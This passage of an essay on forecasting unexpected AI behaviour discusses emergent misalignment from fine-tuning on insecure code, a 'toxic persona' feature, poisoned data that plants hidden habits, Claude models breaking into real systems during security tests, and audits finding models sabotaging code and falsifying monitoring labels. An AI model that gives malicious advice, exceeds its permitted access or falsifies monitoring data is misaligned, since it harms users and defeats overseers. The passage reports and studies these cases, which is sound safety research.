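Understanding the mechanism is usually the hardest part. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one small network, and their measures apply only to modular arithmetic. A long task may also use many mechanisms, each with its own precursor. Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to be less effective when a model must combine many skills.

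Runs without the ability are also hard to obtain for frontier models, which developers usually train only once. Howe suggests building a collection of blocked runs by removing the training data that an ability needs or by changing the architecture so that the ability can't form. Repetition is simple to remove from an artificial language, but it is much less clear what a developer would have to remove from ordinary text to keep a model from learning to plan or deceive.

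Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, hopes that developers will be able to watch for precursors of unsafe behaviour and intervene before it forms. The best evidence so far that this is possible comes from small models learning to copy. This approach also requires someone to have thought of the behaviour beforehand, since otherwise developers have no precursor to look for and no task to fine-tune on.

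## Behaviour that no one had specified in advance

Every forecast so far has had a named target, such as three-digit addition or the step at which a model learns to copy. When nobody has described a behaviour, forecasters have no score to extrapolate and no reason to run a simulation that would show it. More computing power does not help, because someone still has to specify what to compute.

### Conceptual emergence

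The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls something conceptually emergent relative to a theory if describing it effectively requires developing concepts that the theory lacks. The rule of the Game of Life, for example, refers to live cells, dead cells and neighbours, but not to gliders, which are patterns that move. Conway's group was following the R-pentomino by hand, and not looking for moving patterns, when the mathematician Richard Guy noticed the first glider.

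Conceptual emergence is different from being hard to compute. In the Game of Life, finding the number of live cells at step 1,103 takes a long simulation, but anyone who knows the rule can ask for that number beforehand. A glider takes little computation to find, because a program could run every small pattern for a few steps and check whether the same shape reappears somewhere else, but thinking of that check was hard. Bedau's imaginary supercalculator would give the state of every cell at every step, but its output would not identify the five cells of a glider as one travelling object.

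A compact new description of the kind that Krakauer and colleagues look for helps a forecaster only after someone has found it.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

The best-documented case in AI is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and colleagues reported it in February 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they found it by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

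When the researchers asked the model to rate the security of its code, it gave a score of 15 out of 100. They then asked it to rate its alignment, and its score of 40 led them to investigate further. The model refused a request for dangerous instructions, but some of its answers to harmless questions were malicious. For instance, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning almost never gave such answers.

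The flawed code alone did not cause the effect. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes a control experiment in which the answers stayed the same but the users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The model trained on this version showed no misalignment, and neither did one trained on secure code. A forecaster who read only the answers would have had to make the same prediction for both insecure-code datasets.

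The behaviour was easy to measure once someone thought to ask harmless questions. At a rate of 5.9 percent, a sample of 50 answers has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one misaligned answer, so neither rarity nor a lack of computing power explains why it had gone unnoticed.

The Decoder reports that, before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, and the researchers rated the real ones "highly surprising". *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) cites a pre-registered survey, probably the same one, in which experts failed to predict the effect. Even so, the respondents had an easier task than someone forecasting before the experiment, who would have had to think of the result without reading a description of it.

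In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) observe that people describe the training task and its effect with different concepts, such as "producing insecure code" and "being generally evil". This comes close to conceptual emergence, but people already had the concept of malicious advice, and developers already tested for it. Developers had no reason to connect it with insecure code, but both concepts were familiar, which makes emergent misalignment easier to predict than the glider. A behaviour that people have no words for would be harder to predict.

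### What researchers could predict once the effect had a name

Within months, other researchers were producing emergent misalignment on purpose. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with answers that were correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on correct answers did not.

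Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, each of which tends to be active for a recognisable kind of text. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, and amplified each one in the original GPT-4o. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

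Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Strengthening a malicious character makes insecure code more probable, which lowers the loss on the new examples, but that character also gives bad advice about everything else. Soligo and colleagues explain why training doesn't produce a model that behaves badly only on the narrow task. They could reach such a solution by adding a penalty to the training, but the general solution had a lower loss and was less sensitive to small disturbances.

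The toxic persona feature can also give an early warning. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions, and they detected misalignment only when at least 25 percent of the health answers, or 75 percent of the code, was bad. The feature was already substantially more active with 5 percent bad data. This warning resembles a precursor, but it appears at a lower share of bad data rather than at an earlier training step.

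A forecaster can now also estimate the risk before fine-tuning. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on a total of 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to measure 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. Their method has an AI system read a dataset and rate how strongly and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how common the failure is in general and how often the model showed it before fine-tuning.

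Researchers tested the method on the five most capable models, using datasets that were not used to fit the formula. Given one case in which a failure appeared and one in which it did not, the method assigned a higher probability to the case with the failure 80 percent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, and leading models that answered the same questions directly achieved 48 to 65 percent. This is a success for component analysis, although multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in open conversation.

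Other results show how much a forecast depends on details. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and stopping training early usually prevented it. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the broad effect as still contested. Once a behaviour has been named, forecasts about it can be tested, but they may still be wrong.

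### Whether an analysis of the parts could have raised the question

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their task was relatively easy because they already knew which behaviour to explain. They had selected the features using questions that provoked it. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three features linked to sarcasm were still among the top 100. A person could read descriptions of 100 features in an afternoon. Someone who had fine-tuned a model on computer code and found toxic speech on that list would have had good reason to investigate.

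This method would probably have led researchers to ask the question in 2025, but it requires the fine-tuned model, so it counts as monitoring the model's interior, not component analysis. To ask the question earlier, they would have had to work it out from the original model and the 6,000 examples. This is plausible, because Chen and colleagues mention two other projects that use a model's internal activity to forecast unintended behaviour before training. But researchers developed all these methods after the discovery, when they already knew what to look for.

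Chen and colleagues' rating of how broadly a dataset encourages misbehaviour comes closest to a general warning that doesn't specify which failure to expect. The rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that appeared after fine-tuning. They suggest testing whether it can also flag failures left out of the examples the forecaster learns from. Even if it can, the rating is the highest score over a list of known failures, so it might miss a failure that resembles nothing on the list.

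Inspecting the data also has limits. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in a stress test that data can pass an automated screen and still make a small research model misaligned. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that data with little effect on its own can give a model a hidden habit when mixed with clean data. A developer who tested the two datasets separately could therefore find nothing wrong with either.

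That result counts against examining parts in isolation, but not against component analysis in general. Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model in which the contrast with the clean data changes what the network learns from the rest. A forecaster who knew of the effect could look for it in the combined dataset before training. As with the glider, the check is fairly simple, but someone had to discover that it was necessary.

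### Behaviour that depends on the surroundings

Bedau's micro facts include everything that enters a system from outside. For an AI agent, that means users' requests, the contents of web pages, the output of software tools and messages from other agents. The model alone is therefore not enough to derive behaviour that depends on these inputs.

An agent's actions also affect its later inputs. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) give the example of programs that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers respond to the predictions, which changes the prices the programs use to make their next predictions. Similarly, text from language models ends up in the training data of later models. Failures can also spread between connected systems, as when a power cut causes an internet outage that leads to further power cuts. Kolt and colleagues expect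 less severe risks from AI systems that operate in closed environments.

But developers can be wrong about whether an environment is closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet.

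A forecaster with a perfect copy of the model and its instructions could have predicted that the model would try to break into any systems it found, since that was the purpose of the test. To predict that it would enter a real organisation's systems, the forecaster would also have needed to know about the connection to them. A more cautious model might have checked whether the systems were real before breaking in, so the outcome depended on both the model and the configuration error.

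When several agents work together, each one is part of the others' environment. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. Someone who had tested each agent alone would have overestimated how aligned the team was. A forecaster could simulate all the agents as one system, but the simulation would still leave out the system's users and the websites it visits.

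Forecasts about open systems can still be useful if they are conditional. A developer may be able to predict how often an agent will stop when it sees signs that a supposed test is real, without knowing how often such signs will occur. The developer can also limit what reaches the agent, which makes the system less open.

### What monitoring can establish

Monitoring provides direct evidence about the cases it covers. If a tester checks 1,000 randomly chosen answers for a particular fault and finds none, the true rate is probably below 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. That still allows up to 3,000 faults in a million answers. The estimate holds only if the tester would recognise the fault and future users ask similar questions.

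Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same number of questions. Instead of recording whether a query produced the behaviour, they measure the probability that it would. Most of the danger comes from the few riskiest queries, and the riskiest query in a large collection is usually worse than the riskiest in a small one. They found that this increase often follows a regular pattern. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability for the riskiest of *n* queries, then approximately

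−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C*/*n*ᵏ

where *C* and *k* are constants that a forecaster fits to the ten riskiest queries in a test. In the following made-up example, −ln *Q* halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | −ln *Q* | Probability for the riskiest query | How the forecaster knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | Measurement |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Measurement |
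| 10,000 | 2 | 14% | Extrapolation |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | Extrapolation |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 queries once might never see the behaviour. But according to the forecast, 100,000 queries would probably include one that produces it more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information, measuring risk as the probability of a particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. They also forecast how often models answering multiple-choice questions would choose options such as seeking power, with an average error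 of 5 percentage points.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a related theory of extreme values to estimate the chance that at least one future query will exceed a chosen level of risk. If one query in 10,000 exceeds that level on average, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 10,000 independent queries will. Developers can therefore forecast a behaviour they have never observed, provided they can define it and measure its probability.

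Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source, but they warn that attackers may adapt to a model and people may use it in new ways. In most of the experiments, their largest forecasts covered about 100,000 queries, while deployed models process billions.

A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that a fault is absent when nobody is looking for it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model has some harmful habit. If tests with a 90 percent chance of revealing the habit find nothing, the probability falls to about 2 percent. If the tests have only a 5 percent chance of revealing it, because nobody designed them for such a habit, the probability falls only to about 19 percent. For a habit nobody has described, we usually don't know which chance of detection is closer to the truth.

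In its review of its security tests, what Anthropic found depended on which transcripts it searched. A first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that also involved internet access but that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and searched the 9.2 million that contained such signs for misconduct. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is strong evidence that few or no similar break-ins remained undetected in those transcripts, but the second search was not designed to find misconduct that left no trace of internet access.

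### Searches without a fixed list of behaviours

Testers arguably no longer have to list every behaviour in advance, because AI systems can search much more broadly. Anthropic describes a tool called Petri, in which AI agents create test situations for another model. It also describes a method of searching for whole categories of user request that lead a model to act out of character. An AI evaluator can read thousands of the resulting conversations and flag anything that seems wrong, including behaviour nobody had listed.

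Such a search would very probably have found emergent misalignment, since a few dozen harmless questions were enough to reveal it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported that it had searched for serious misconduct in models from several developers and found cases including sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used for monitoring AI. These searches used simulations, so they show what the models can do under certain conditions but not how often they do it in actual use.

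Researchers can also measure how good the evaluators are. Anthropic's AuditBench is a collection of 56 models in which researchers deliberately planted hidden behaviours, so that others can test methods for finding them. If an evaluator finds most of these, then its finding nothing in a new model is stronger evidence that there is nothing to find. However, its builders had to think of every behaviour in the collection, and an evaluator may do worse on one that nobody would have thought of. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also cautions that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

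Broad searches are worst at finding behaviours that appear only in unusual circumstances. Clarke and colleagues' models mostly behaved normally unless the request contained a particular feature, so an evaluator that never included it would have found little. Running more conversations improves the odds, but there are far too many possible requests to try them all.

An evaluator also has to recognise that a behaviour matters. Language models learn their concepts largely from human writing, which includes many examples of malice, so they are well suited to noticing malicious advice. They may be no better than people at noticing a pattern that nobody has written about. Such a pattern could appear in thousands of transcripts without any evaluator flagging it, just as someone reading a list of live cells in the Game of Life could miss a glider moving across the grid.
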